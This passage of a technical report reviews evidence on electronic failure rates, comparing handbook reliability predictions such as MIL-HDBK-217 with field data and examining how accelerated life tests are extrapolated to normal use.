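Falling failure rates had appeared in test data before Proschan's paper. Peter and colleagues cite two 1961 reports, by Milligan and by Pettinato and McLaughlin, that indicated electronic systems' failure rates fell with age. Defenders of the constant rate treated such results as anomalies and later gave them names such as "endless burn-in". Peter and colleagues take this history largely from McLinn, who wrote in 1990 that attachment to familiar models may have driven the defence more than science or logic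 did. From 1963 the defenders had a respectable statistical answer, since a mixture of good and bad units, each with a constant rate, would produce the same data. But a customer who buys a random unit from that mixture still faces a hazard rate that falls with age, and a single constant rate will understate the early failures.

The bathtub curve offered a compromise by confining the falling rate to a short period of early failures, followed by a long flat stretch. In 1971 Peck published semiconductor test data in which the rate kept falling for many thousands of hours. People at the time blamed a few abnormal devices, or "freaks", while others later called it an extended period of early failures. Bellcore and the automotive engineers' society SAE then lengthened that period in their methods, to 10,000 and 100,000 hours respectively. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics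 applications* calls the change arbitrary. Telephone equipment still has many years to run after 10,000 hours, which is a little over a year of continuous use. But 100,000 hours is more than eleven years, and if those are hours of driving, no car would reach the flat part of the curve.

In 1981 Wong went further and announced the demise of the bathtub curve. The following year Ryerson, who defended the constant rate, claimed that data against it had been fraudulently manipulated, but according to Peter and colleagues he offered no analysis to support this. In 1989 Wong and Lindstrom proposed a replacement, the roller-coaster curve, in which the hazard rate falls overall but has humps.

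Humps in the hazard rate appear when a small group of flawed parts wears out long before the rest. Suppose that 98% of a batch has a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, while a defect makes the other 2% wear out at around two years, with a Weibull shape parameter of 4. The hazard rate of the batch climbs to about 1.6% a year shortly before the two-year mark and returns to 0.1% by year four. An engineer who stopped watching after six months would see a constant rate, and one who started at eighteen months might conclude that the whole batch was wearing out. The physical explanation is more useful than the shape of the curve because it gives the engineer a reason to look for the defect.

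Airline maintenance engineers had meanwhile collected broader evidence. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* is a guide to a study that Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines published for the Defense Department in 1978. United had plotted the chance of failure against age for many aircraft components, to check that longer intervals between overhauls did no harm, and the curves fell into six patterns.

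| Pattern | How the hazard rate changes with age | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bathtub: high, then level or slowly rising, then marked wear-out | 4% |
| B | Level or slowly rising, then marked wear-out | 2% |
| C | Steady rise with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% |
| E | Constant at all ages | 14% |
| F | High when new, then level or rising very slowly | 68% |

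Both sides can use these figures. Only 4% of the items followed the bathtub curve, and only 14% had a constant hazard rate throughout. Yet 89% (patterns D, E and F) showed no wear-out zone, and Nowlan and Heap thought pattern F applied particularly to electronic equipment. After the early failures, a constant rate would have described most items fairly well.

However, the items were mostly whole assemblies, which limits what the study can show about parts. After years of repairs, an assembly contains parts of many ages, and Drenick's theorem predicts a roughly constant failure rate for it even if the parts wear out. Nowlan and Heap found marked wear-out mainly in simple items, such as tyres, brake pads and compressor blades, and in complex items with one dominant failure mode. The percentages also count types of item, not failures, and there are no data on how items that left service early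 would have behaved when old.

A later analysis of US Navy submarines also found no relation between age and reliability for most components. According to Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, a component counted as ageing only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least a tenth of the variation. At that slope, a failure rate of 10% a year would take 33 years to reach 20%. This threshold is sensible for planning overhauls, but the components with "no relation" include some whose failure rates were slowly rising.

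### What large disk fleets show

Disk drives provide some of the best public data on failures, because data centres run thousands of similar units and log each replacement. *Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) analysed logs from 2001 to 2006 for about 100,000 drives at supercomputing centres and internet companies. The manufacturers' datasheets gave mean times to failure of 1 to 1.5 million hours, equivalent to annual failure rates of 0.58% to 0.88%. Customers replaced an average of 3.01% of their drives a year, 3.4 times the higher datasheet rate.

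Part of the gap comes from the definition of a failure. One vendor reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of the drives customers returned. Even after Schroeder and Gibson scaled the replacement rates down to allow for this, most were still more than twice the datasheet rate. Network Computing's *The Truth About Storage Reliability* puts the gap at typically more than four times, both in Schroeder and Gibson's study and in Google's 2007 study of its own drives. That is somewhat higher than Schroeder and Gibson's own average.

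Testing whether the rate is constant requires data over time, not just an error in the average. Schroeder and Gibson followed the drives of one supercomputer for five years. Replacement rates nearly doubled from the first year to the second, or from the second to the third, depending on the group of drives. In the fourth and fifth years they were seven to ten times the datasheet rate, although the drives were still within their nominal life. There was hardly any sign of early failures, perhaps because factory and installation tests had caught them, and no later period with a constant rate.

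Failures also came in clusters. The computer had 20 or more replacements in nearly a fifth of all months, whereas independent failures at a constant rate would produce that many in fewer than one month in 400. Much of this excess reflects the rising rate, since the monthly counts for the second and third years alone were compatible with a constant rate. But even within single years, the number of replacements in one period was correlated with the number in the period before, with coefficients of 0.4 to 0.8. Shared conditions such as a hot machine room could produce this correlation.

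These drives are reasonably strong evidence against a bathtub curve with a flat bottom, but they do not show that memory chips or resistors wear out within five years. Drives have motors, bearings and moving heads, and even MIL-HDBK-217 has a hazard rate for motors that rises with age. All the drives in the supercomputer also aged together, so a change in how strictly the staff tested them could look like ageing. Schroeder and Gibson found a similar rise in a second set of drives from dozens of separate sites, which makes that explanation less likely.

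More recent figures look steadier. Backblaze (2026), a cloud storage company that publishes its drive records, reported an annual failure rate of 1.36% across 344,196 drives for 2025, down from 1.55% in 2024. It describes the lifetime rate of 1.30% as consistent from quarter to quarter. The drives, operator and definition of failure all differ from those in Schroeder and Gibson's study, so the lower rate does not contradict it.

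A steady fleet rate also doesn't mean that each drive has a constant hazard rate, because the company keeps adding new drives and retiring old ones. Suppose a fleet always has equal numbers of drives in their first, second, third, fourth and fifth years, which fail at 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 1.8% and 2.6% a year. The fleet's rate would be 1.36% every year, although the oldest drives fail six and a half times as often as the newest. Differences in age also affect comparisons between models. For the first quarter of 2026, Backblaze reported an annual rate of 0.85% for its drives of 20 terabytes or more, against 1.24% for the whole fleet, and presented this as proof that reliability can scale with capacity. More than nine-tenths of the drives installed that quarter were of this size, so the large drives are probably newer than the rest. They may well be more reliable too, but showing that requires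 comparing drives of equal age.

### When a constant rate is good enough

A constant rate is harmless for a large fleet with a stable mix of ages. Backblaze could use its 2025 rate to order about 1,170 replacement drives a quarter. But an average would have misled the buyer of a single new supercomputer with roughly 3,400 drives. Its replacement rate averaged 3.4% a year, or about 116 drives, but the staff would have needed between 170 and 300 in each of the last two years.

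Assuming a constant failure rate also makes sense for failures caused by outside shocks. It makes sense too for electronics that the owner will retire before wear-out starts, if burn-in or screening has already removed most of the weak units. For these cases, Peter and colleagues go too far when they call every method based on a constant rate fundamentally flawed.

Assuming a constant hazard rate misleads most when a decision depends on a part's age. Under that assumption, burn-in cannot improve a batch, and replacing a working part in advance always wastes money. Suppose a part with a mean life of ten years has already run for five. If its hazard rate is constant, it has a 39% chance of failing in the next five years, the same as a new part. If it wears out with a Weibull shape parameter of 3, the chance is 46% for the old part and less than 9% for a new one.

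Assuming a constant failure rate is more dangerous with back-up units. A storage system that keeps two copies of data on separate drives loses data if the second drive fails while the first is being rebuilt. Designers commonly estimate that risk by scaling an annual failure rate down to the few hours a rebuild takes, and Schroeder and Gibson warn that this may give a poor estimate. If both drives are the same age and share a hot room, the second is most likely to fail around the time the first does.

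## How predictions have compared with field failures

An owner who records operating hours and failures can calculate an observed MTBF and compare it with the one an engineer predicted before the equipment existed. A ratio of observed to predicted MTBF of 4 means the equipment ran, on average, four times as long between failures as predicted. Comparing several products also shows whether the method ranked their reliability correctly.

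### The Air Force's check of ground equipment

In 1967 the Rome Air Development Center hired the contractor TRW to find out how accurate existing predictions were. *Reliability Prediction and Demonstration for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Bellinger, Pittler and Shelton, 1968) compared predicted and observed MTBFs for 34 items of ground equipment, including computers, displays and power supplies. The designs dated from 1959 to 1967 and used parts ranging from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. TRW made new predictions with MIL-HDBK-217A and with the centre's own *Reliability Notebook*, applying the notebook once assuming high-grade parts and once assuming low-grade parts.

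With MIL-HDBK-217A, 28 of the 34 items did better than predicted. The ratio of observed to predicted MTBF ranged from 0.14 to more than 90, with a median of about 5. The notebook's predictions were closer when the engineers assumed high-grade parts. Twelve were within a factor of two of the MTBF the Air Force observed, 13 were less than half of it, and nine were at least twice as high. The assumed grade made a large difference. One power supply's observed MTBF was 26.5 times the prediction for high-grade parts and 255 times the prediction for low-grade parts.

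The contractors' original predictions, where Bellinger and colleagues had them, gave ratios between 0.1 and 8.8, a narrower range than either published method gave. The contractors may have known the real temperatures and loads in their equipment, whereas TRW used a standard set of assumptions.

The predictions worked much better for digital equipment than for analog. The notebook's high-grade predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the observed MTBFs of the 14 digital items, but only 0.27 for the 20 analog ones (1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none). For MIL-HDBK-217A the correlations were 0.60 and 0.19. The figure of 0.96 depends heavily on one control unit, whose observed MTBF was more than four times that of any other digital item. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.77 (recalculated from the published tables). The notebook's predictions still ranked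 the digital items well, with a rank correlation above 0.8. However, this was a fairly easy test because the predicted MTBFs ran from about 200 hours to nearly 50,000, and a method that did little more than count parts might have put the items in roughly the right order.

Bellinger and colleagues also fitted corrections to the notebook's predictions. For nine digital items, the correction reduced the average ratio from 4.9 to 1.6. They tested it on the same nine items they had used to fit it, so the improvement is weak evidence that it would work on new equipment. The Rome engineer who evaluated the study concluded that digital and analog equipment needed separate methods and that the prediction process needed major improvements. Five years later, the centre issued its first edition of the handbook.

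### Avionics and commercial products

Peter and colleagues collected later comparisons for 14 products, half of them from aircraft.

| Aircraft unit | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio selector | 12,400 | 6,706 | 0.54 |
| Bleed air control | 44,000 | 28,261 | 0.64 |
| PW2000 engine control | 10,889 | 42,000 | 3.9 |
| JT9D engine control | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4.0 |
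| Spoiler control | 8,800 | 62,979 | 7.2 |
| Processor board | 20,450 | 243,902 | 11.9 |
| Yaw damper | 4,600 | 55,993 | 12.2 |

The other seven were computer products, with ratios from 2.0 for a disk drive to 11.8 for an office workstation. Twelve of the 14 products did better than predicted, and the median ratio was about 4. The ratios varied too much for a buyer to correct the predictions by dividing every predicted failure rate by four. Among the seven aircraft units, the yaw damper had the lowest prediction but ran eight times as long between failures as the audio selector, which had the third highest. The rank correlation for the seven was −0.21, so the predictions were no use for ranking them. Seven units from several different studies are too few to show that this is typical.

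The text of the appendix by Peter and colleagues contradicts its table in two places. They write that office workstations and PC servers in a 1991 study by Hergatt had MTBFs "three orders of magnitude" above the predictions, or a factor of 1,000, but the ratios in the table are 11.8 and 7.5, about one order of magnitude. They also write that computer products studied by Wood and Elerath in 1994 fell considerably short of their predictions, but the table shows them lasting two to five times longer than predicted. The table is probably right. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications*, which shares two authors with the appendix, reports that Tandem Computers products lasted 1.5 to 5 times longer than predicted, apparently based on the same study.

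The critique also describes how Brown, an engineer at Northrop Grumman, compared the handbook's prediction with field failures of the plastic-packaged parts in an airborne radar. The field data covered 300,000 operating hours between 1993 and 1999. The prediction could be too high or too low, depending on which quality factor from 0.25 to 10 an engineer chose. An engineer who already knows the field result can always find a factor that reproduces it, so a close match is meaningful only if the engineer fixed the factor in advance.

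### The Army survey

Defence systems fell much further short of their predictions. The Army's systems analysis agency asked organisations across the Defense Department for predicted and demonstrated MTBFs on communications equipment, missile launchers, aviation training systems and other programmes. Jais and colleagues kept only the predictions based solely on MIL-HDBK-217 or handbooks derived from it. The predicted MTBF was between 1.2 and 218 times the demonstrated one, so every system failed more often than predicted. At the worst ratio, a system with a predicted MTBF of 10,000 hours would have failed about every 46 hours.

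They also tested whether the predictions ranked the systems correctly. According to Peter and colleagues, the rank correlation showed that the predictions could not be used to compare systems. This counts against the defence that the handbook is meant only for comparison, although the systems tested, such as a missile launcher and a training system, were not rival designs for the same job.

The demonstrated figures came from both tests and field use, and a system under test may still contain faults that its developers will later fix. Such faults are common. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* reports that about half of 52 major defence systems in Defense Department test reports from 2006 to 2011 missed their required reliability. The survey is therefore good evidence that a programme manager should not expect a system to reach its predicted MTBF in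 testing, but weaker evidence of how the surveyed systems performed after years of service.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

| Comparison | Equipment | Observed ÷ predicted MTBF | Observed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellinger and colleagues, with 217A | 34 ground items | 0.14 to over 90 | The field |
| Peter and colleagues, collected studies | 14 aircraft and computer products | 0.54 to 12.2 | The field or tests |
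| Jais and colleagues | Defence systems | 0.005 to 0.83 | Tests and the field |

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted as a failure. Suppose 100 units with a predicted MTBF of 40,000 hours each run for 10,000 hours. Technicians remove 50 units as faulty, but 20 of them work normally on the test bench. Of the 30 real failures, 18 come from design faults, rough handling or poor maintenance, and 12 from parts.

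| What counts as a failure | Failures | Observed MTBF (hours) | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every removal | 50 | 20,000 | 0.50 |
| Every confirmed failure | 30 | 33,300 | 0.83 |
| Part failures only | 12 | 83,300 | 2.1 |

The same prediction can thus look twice too optimistic or twice too pessimistic for the same fleet. A handbook total covers only part failures, so the last row is the fairest test of its failure rates. An operator who has to pay for the removals will care more about the first row. The trade publisher Reliabilityweb calls comparisons between predicted and operational MTBFs misleading, because the operational figure also reflects how people use and maintain the product. That objection is reasonable if people use the prediction only to choose parts, but not if they use it to order spares.

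IEEE 1413, the disclosure standard, lists what a set of field data should contain, including the number of units, their ages at failure, the loads on them and any returned products in which nobody could reproduce the fault. The table of 14 products has none of this information. A different definition of failure might move some of its ratios closer to 1 and others further away.

Differences in how failures are defined cannot fully explain the gap between predicted and observed failure rates. In a second data set, on 216 transmitters, receivers, computers and displays, Bellinger and colleagues counted every failure that interrupted operation unless it had an outside cause such as a power cut. The count included design faults, maintenance errors and worn-out parts, although the predictions covered mainly sudden part failures. Counting so broadly should have pushed the observed failure rates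 above the predicted ones. The predicted rates were still generally too high, so the failure rates used for the parts must have been too pessimistic.

The age of the equipment also matters. Each of those 216 units had run for about 8,000 to 10,000 hours before the count began, which gave technicians time to find many of the early faults. The Army survey included results from development tests, where such faults still count. This difference would push the two comparisons in opposite directions even if the handbook's rates were equally good for both.

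As parts improved, older failure rates also became pessimistic. The handbook's compilers reduced the complexity factor for memory chips twentyfold between revisions E and F, according to *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications*. Military contractors, however, had a reason to make optimistic assumptions, because they could lose the contract if the predicted MTBF was low. None of the comparisons separates these causes well enough to show how much each contributed.

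### Nine versions of one radio

A better test of ranking uses rival designs for the same job, because buyers choose between such designs. In 1987 the Army tested nine vendors' candidates for a combat radio called SINCGARS. Cushing, Mortin and colleagues (1993), in *Comparison of Electronics-Reliability Assessment Approaches*, compared the results with the predictions from MIL-HDBK-217.

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Rank | Observed MTBF (hours) | Rank |
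|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3,080 | 1 | 3,612 | 2 |
| H | 2,840 | 2 | 1,160 | 4 |
| G | 2,450 | 3 | 472 | 6 |
| F | 2,304 | 4 | 6,903 | 1 |
| D | 2,000 | 5= | 624 | 5 |
| E | 2,000 | 5= | 51 | 9 |
| C | 1,845 | 7 | 2,174 | 3 |
| B | 1,269 | 8 | 74 | 8 |
| A | 811 | 9 | 98 | 7 |

Six of the nine radios did worse than predicted, one by a factor of 39, and three did better. The radios also differed from each other far more than predicted. The highest predicted MTBF was less than four times the lowest, but the highest observed MTBF was 135 times the lowest. The calculation evidently left out most of the factors that made some radios more reliable than others.

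The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.54. This figure was calculated from the published table for this report and does not appear in Cushing and colleagues or Peter and colleagues. With nine cases, a correlation has to reach 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so chance could have produced this one. But nine cases are also too few to show that the predictions were useless, since an approximate 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly 0.9.

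The nine radios form 35 pairs, excluding the pair from vendors D and E, whose predictions were equal. The predictions put the more reliable radio first in 24 of them, or 69%; guessing would average half. A buyer who took the radio with the highest prediction would have got the second most reliable of the nine. A buyer who required a predicted MTBF of at least 2,000 hours would have rejected vendor C, whose radio was the third most reliable, and kept vendor E, whose radio failed about every two days.

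Peter and colleagues correctly conclude that the predictions did not rank the radios accurately, but they do not mention that the two radios with the lowest predictions were among the three worst performers. The observed ranking is also uncertain, since a test of a reliable radio may produce very few failures. If vendor F's figure of 6,903 hours came from only two failures, for example, the 90% interval for its true MTBF would run from about 2,200 to 39,000 hours. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between vendors E and F, but the order of the best three could easily be wrong.

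Handbook predictions produced no significant ranking for either the radios or the Army's varied systems. Together, these results make it hard to defend using the handbook to choose between suppliers. The 1968 ground equipment results give some support for that use, but only where the differences between items were very large and the circuits were digital. None of these comparisons tests the handbook's narrower use, comparing two versions of a board from the same design team. The vendor's skill and factory would be the same for both versions, so the handbook could leave them out without changing the order.

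### Different handbooks for the same boards

Jones and Hayes made parts-count predictions for circuit boards in a Loughborough University field-failure database, using five methods. The predictions differed greatly from the observed failure rates and from one another. A summary of the work, *A Comparison of Electronic Reliability Prediction Methodologies*, lists the methods as MIL-HDBK-217E, the British Telecom and Siemens handbooks, the French CNET method and Bellcore's. The disagreement among the methods matters because different handbooks should give similar totals for the same board if their rates describe a property of the parts.

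*A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* reproduces the results for one telecommunications board with 149 components of 18 types. All the handbooks treated the board as less reliable than it proved to be. (One clause in the critique reverses the direction, but the rest of the passage makes the meaning clear.)

Jones and Hayes also found that the methods were sensitive to widely different physical parameters. Moving a design to a hotter enclosure, for instance, might change one method's prediction a lot and another's hardly at all. Switching handbooks could therefore change which of two designs an engineer prefers, and a buyer cannot compare a Bellcore figure from one supplier with a Siemens figure from another. The study used parts counts, so it does not show whether the more detailed parts-stress calculations would have agreed better.

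Peter and colleagues report that a later study of cooling fans and their controllers, by Oh and others (2013), found a similar disagreement. The errors were 469% to 663% in the MTBFs from MIL-HDBK-217 and 70% to 300% in those from Telcordia SR-332. SR-332 was more accurate, but an error of 300% would still mislead anyone ordering spares.

Two engineers using the same handbook can also get different predictions. In a University of Maryland thesis, *Assessment of FIDES Reliability Prediction Methodology*, Gaonkar concludes that FIDES predictions are not reproducible because they depend on subjective factors that different people set differently. This weakens one of the main attractions of a handbook for buyers, that a reviewer can repeat the supplier's calculation.

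### Physics of failure and the field

Most of the people who assembled this evidence prefer physics of failure. CALCE engineers helped to write the appendix, the avionics critique, the Army survey and the comparison that includes the radio test. Some of the aircraft data come from earlier papers by Pecht, who co-wrote both the appendix and the critique. A collection made by critics may contain more bad predictions than a random sample would. The most favourable results for a handbook-type method, such as PRISM's predictions to within 18% for three Raytheon units, come from its supporters.

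The 1968 study, which the Air Force commissioned, and the Loughborough group, which had its own database, both found that predictions for individual items were often wrong by large factors. This central finding therefore does not depend on the critics.

Physics of failure has no comparable record. Peter and colleagues give figures for 23 products whose handbook predictions were checked, including the nine radios, but they give no comparison of a physics-of-failure prediction with the life of electronic equipment in the field. The avionics critique has none either, and its only practical test is on the cracked helicopter gear, a mechanical part. Peter and colleagues cite five works on combining failure mechanisms and similar problems, but they don't quote both a predicted and an observed life from any of them. Published field comparisons may therefore exist, but two of the papers most strongly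 in favor of the method do not use them.

Physics-of-failure predictions have agreed with laboratory tests. Libot and Milesi, for example, predicted 23 solder-joint lifetimes to within a factor of two. This error is not comparable with the handbook's much larger ratios, because when a part wears out, a small error in its predicted life can become a large error in the predicted number of early failures. Suppose that 1,000 products each contain one solder joint with a predicted median life of 4.3 years and a Weibull shape parameter of 5. The model predicts about nine failures in the first 1.8 years. If the true median is half the predicted one, there will be about 250 failures, nearly 30 times as many as predicted. If it is double, there will probably be none.

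Loads are also less certain in the field than in those tests, and failures have more causes. A physical analysis of the chips and solder joints in the nine radios would probably have been too optimistic, as the handbook was, because it too would have omitted software faults and assembly mistakes.

Physics-of-failure predictions are harder to compare with field failures than handbook predictions are. Someone has to cut open the failed units to find out whether the predicted mechanism was responsible, and has to know the loads on each unit. Designers who act on a prediction may also prevent the failures that would have tested it. If a product has no solder failures in ten years, that is consistent with a predicted median life of 50 years, but equally consistent with one of 500, so it does not show that the method can predict how many products will fail, which is the standard its advocates apply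 to the handbook.

In the Army survey, Jais and colleagues recommend replacing handbook prediction with a method that doesn't rely on physical calculation alone. Developers would start with reliability data from comparable systems, past test results and expert judgement. They would then draw up a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can make the system fail, and use it to decide where the design needs more testing. Jais and colleagues present this as a way for managers to control risk early in a design, when information is limited. Its accuracy has also yet to be tested against field data.

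## Extrapolating from accelerated tests to normal use

Most electronic parts last too long for engineers to wait for failures before a product goes on sale. In an accelerated life test, engineers run the parts at a higher temperature, voltage or humidity than in service so that they fail sooner, and then calculate how long they would last under normal conditions. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a satellite maker that has eight months to test components meant to serve for 10 or 15 years. Each month of testing must therefore represent 15 to 22.5 months in orbit.

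Both prediction methods depend on accelerated tests. The parts-stress models in MIL-HDBK-217 were fitted to test results as well as field records, according to Peter and colleagues, and SR-332 lets an engineer update a handbook failure rate with laboratory data. Physics of failure depends on accelerated tests even more, because they supply the constants in its equations, including those in the solder-cycling formula.

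The calculation assumes that higher stress speeds up the process that would break the part in normal use and does nothing else. If the whole process runs 50 times faster in the test, 100 test hours do the damage of 5,000 hours of service. If the stress also starts another process, or speeds up one process more than another, no single factor converts test time into service time.

Even a test that only runs the product more often relies on an assumption of this kind. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week it would last about ten months, if the number of loads to failure does not depend on how quickly they are run. This assumption is false for some copier parts, which last for more copies when the machine prints faster. A fast test would overestimate the life of those parts in a lightly used machine.

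### The Arrhenius acceleration factor

Temperature is one of the most common means of acceleration. Engineers usually start from the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of a chemical reaction is proportional to exp(−E_a/kT). Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(E_a/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

- AF is the number of hours of normal use that one test hour represents.
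- E_a is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), the energy barrier that the reaction has to overcome.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, or 1/11,605.
- T_use and T_test are the temperatures of the part itself in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273.15.

For a test at 125 °C (398.15 K) and normal use at 55 °C (328.15 K), the formula reduces to AF = exp(6.218 E_a). Suppose a manufacturer runs 77 devices at 125 °C for 1,000 hours and none fails. At 60% confidence, a level chip makers often use, the zero-failure limit is λ = ln(2.5)/T, or 0.916/T, where T is now the total equivalent device-hours at 55 °C.

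| Assumed E_a | Acceleration factor | Service time that each device represents | Equivalent device-hours | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 1.4 years | 0.93 million | 990 FIT |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years | 6.0 million | 153 FIT |
| 1.0 eV | 501 | 57 years | 38.6 million | 24 FIT |

The devices, the oven and the result are the same in every row. The limit changes 42-fold because it depends on the assumed activation energy, which a test at one temperature with no failures cannot determine. Raising the confidence level from 60% to 95% would multiply each limit by only 3.3. The published activation energies for gradual oxide breakdown, from 0.3 to 2 eV, would give acceleration factors from about 6 to 250,000.

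To measure the activation energy, engineers need failures at two or more temperatures. If the median lives are t₁ at temperature T₁ and t₂ at T₂, then

E_a = k ln(t₁/t₂)/(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

Small errors in the measured lives become large errors in the acceleration factor. With a true activation energy of 0.7 eV, parts last 3.3 times as long at 125 °C as at 150 °C. An engineer who measured that ratio 20% too high would calculate an activation energy of 0.81 eV, and the acceleration factor from 125 °C down to 55 °C would rise from 78 to 150. The error grows because the two test temperatures are only 25 °C apart, while normal use is 70 °C below the cooler test.

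Escobar and Meeker prefer the term "quasi-activation energy" because degradation usually takes several chemical steps, each with its own barrier. The equation still works if one slow step controls the rate, but they consider this a strong assumption that can't be completely verified in most applications. Henry Eyring's more detailed theory of reaction rates multiplies the acceleration factor by a power of T_test/T_use. In Escobar and Meeker's example of a fault in a device's metal layer, with an energy of 1.2 eV, this raises the factor from 491 to 586. The practical difference is smaller than this 19% increase, because fitting the Eyring version to test data would also give a different energy, which would offset much of the change.

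The Arrhenius equation has worked well in some applications. Wayne Nelson, a statistician whom Escobar and Meeker quote, wrote that when data on motor insulation do not fit the equation, the data are suspect rather than the equation. That confidence comes from long experience with one kind of material, and a manufacturer of a new chip has no such experience to rely on.

### New and hidden mechanisms

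In *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, an earlier paper on how the method misleads its users, Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned that predicting life at moderate conditions from tests at high stress raises serious concerns. According to Quanterion's *Using Accelerated Life Testing to Assess Warranty Risk*, the greatest danger is that the failures in the test may not be the ones that occur in normal use.

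Escobar and Meeker describe tests of a laminate of mylar and polyurethane used to insulate high-performance electromagnets. Engineers tested it at five electric fields between 100 and 361 kilovolts per millimetre to estimate its life at 50. At the four lower fields, the logarithm of the life fell almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the field. The lives at the highest field did not fit this line, and insulation engineers suggested that heat had built up in the material, an effect that was unimportant at lower fields. The statisticians therefore left the highest field out of their fit. If the engineers had tested only at the two highest fields, they could have drawn a straight line through the results with no sign that it was wrong.

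Engineers studying light-emitting diodes ran into the same problem. They measured light output at six temperatures and two currents, and counted a diode as failed when its output fell to 60% of the initial value. None failed during the test, so the engineers extended each diode's curve forward in time to estimate when it would. They then extrapolated from these estimates to predict life in normal use, at 20 °C and 20 milliamperes. A new failure mode appeared at the harshest combination, 130 °C and 40 milliamperes, and the first attempts to include those results gave physically impossible lives in normal use. In a related analysis, a model with an extra term fit the data better at high temperature and current, but it predicted that diodes would fail sooner in normal use than in the test.

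These errors were easy to catch because the answers were absurd. A failure mechanism masked by a faster one is harder to detect. Suppose a device can fail by two independent mechanisms, each at a constant rate. The rate of mechanism A rises steeply with temperature (activation energy 1.0 eV), while that of mechanism B rises slowly (0.3 eV). The table gives failures per million hours.

| Temperature | Mechanism A | Mechanism B | Total | Share from B |
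|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C (test) | 5,596 | 335 | 5,931 | 6% |
| 125 °C (test) | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 17% |
| 55 °C (use) | 2 | 31 | 33 | 94% |

An engineer who fitted a single activation energy to the two test totals would get 0.93 eV and predict 3.7 failures per million hours at 55 °C, or a mean life of 30 years. The true mean life is 3.5 years. The fit to the test data is perfect because two constants can always fit two points. Most of the failed devices would show mechanism A if opened, but eliminating it would hardly change the failure rate in service. Fitting a separate activation energy for each mechanism would give the right answer, but only if the test produced enough of the rarer failures to estimate how their rate depends on temperature.

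Raising the temperature can even slow a failure mechanism down. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity. Air at 25 °C and 60% relative humidity drops to about 3% in an oven at 85 °C, and a part prone to corrosion may last longer there than on a shelf. Porter, in *Wrong Method*, describes pneumatic valves that failed at one temperature but worked well at any higher or lower one. A test at one or two fixed temperatures would probably have missed the fault. To find such faults, Porter, who managed development at a testing company, recommends applying all the stresses at once in random combinations.

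Testing under random combinations of extreme stress is useful for finding weaknesses but is a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. In a later paper, Meeker lists predicting life from a highly accelerated life test (HALT) as a pitfall. In a HALT, engineers force a few units to fail, look for the cause and change the design if the same failure could happen in service. They can misjudge whether it could, and Escobar and Meeker cite a costly effort to remove a failure mode that would never have occurred in actual use.

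### Test units and production units

The units tested in the laboratory may also differ from those customers buy. Sandia National Laboratories' *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015) describes extreme cases in which engineers test a minimal number of units, often from a pre-production lot, at a single very high stress. If few or no units fail, some engineers claim to have demonstrated a particular level of reliability in normal use. That claim depends on an assumed relation between stress and failure, which a test at a single stress level cannot check, as with the 77 chips at 125 °C.

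The extrapolation also depends on the factory making later units in the same way as the tested ones. Suppose a change on the production line introduces a defect into 1% of devices. Tests of earlier prototypes could not reveal it. Even a random sample of 77 devices from the changed line would have a 46% chance of containing no defective device, and heating that sample could not reveal the defect.

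### Rival models of gate-oxide breakdown

In the E model, the equation given earlier for gate-oxide breakdown, life falls exponentially as the electric field E rises. Its supporters argue that the field weakens chemical bonds in the oxide until they break. In the rival 1/E model, life is t = B exp(G/E), where B and G are fitted constants. In this model, the damage comes from the small current that the field drives through the oxide.

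Suppose tests give a median life of 10 hours at 11 megavolts per centimetre and 100 hours at 10. Both models can fit these two results exactly.

| Field (MV/cm) | Median life, E model | Median life, 1/E model |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (test) | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 10.5 | 32 hours | 30 hours |
| 10 (test) | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 9 | 1,000 hours | 1,670 hours |
| 8 | 1.1 years | 6.4 years |
| 5 (use) | 1,100 years | 1.1 billion years |

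A third test at 10.5 would not help, because the two-hour difference would be too small to detect given the ordinary scatter between specimens. At 5 megavolts per centimetre, the predictions differ by a factor of a million.

Both lives are for small test specimens. A chip with more oxide has a shorter life, because it fails when the weakest spot in any of its transistors breaks down. If a chip has 10,000 times as much oxide as a specimen, and lives follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5, its median life is 1/464 of the specimen's. The manufacturer would have to redesign the chip under the E model, which gives a life of about two and a half years, but could sell it under the other model, which gives about two and a half million years.

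The table also shows that a test at 8 megavolts per centimetre could distinguish the two models. Half the specimens should fail within 1.1 years if the E model is right, but only after 6.4 years if the 1/E model is. In the 1990s, researchers ran tests of this kind for months or years, at weaker fields than usual. The results mostly favoured the E model for oxides thicker than about five nanometres. They did not establish which model fits the thinner oxides of later chips, for which many engineers instead model lifetime as a power of the voltage. A designer who cannot tell which model applies can take the E model as the cautious choice, because it always predicts the shorter life at fields below the tested range. The chip may then have a lower operating voltage or a thicker oxide than it needs.

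Engineers have also tried other equations. Escobar and Meeker mention that, for the same tests on 21-nanometre oxides, Boyko and Gerlach used the logarithm of the voltage and Klinger added second-order terms for voltage and temperature.

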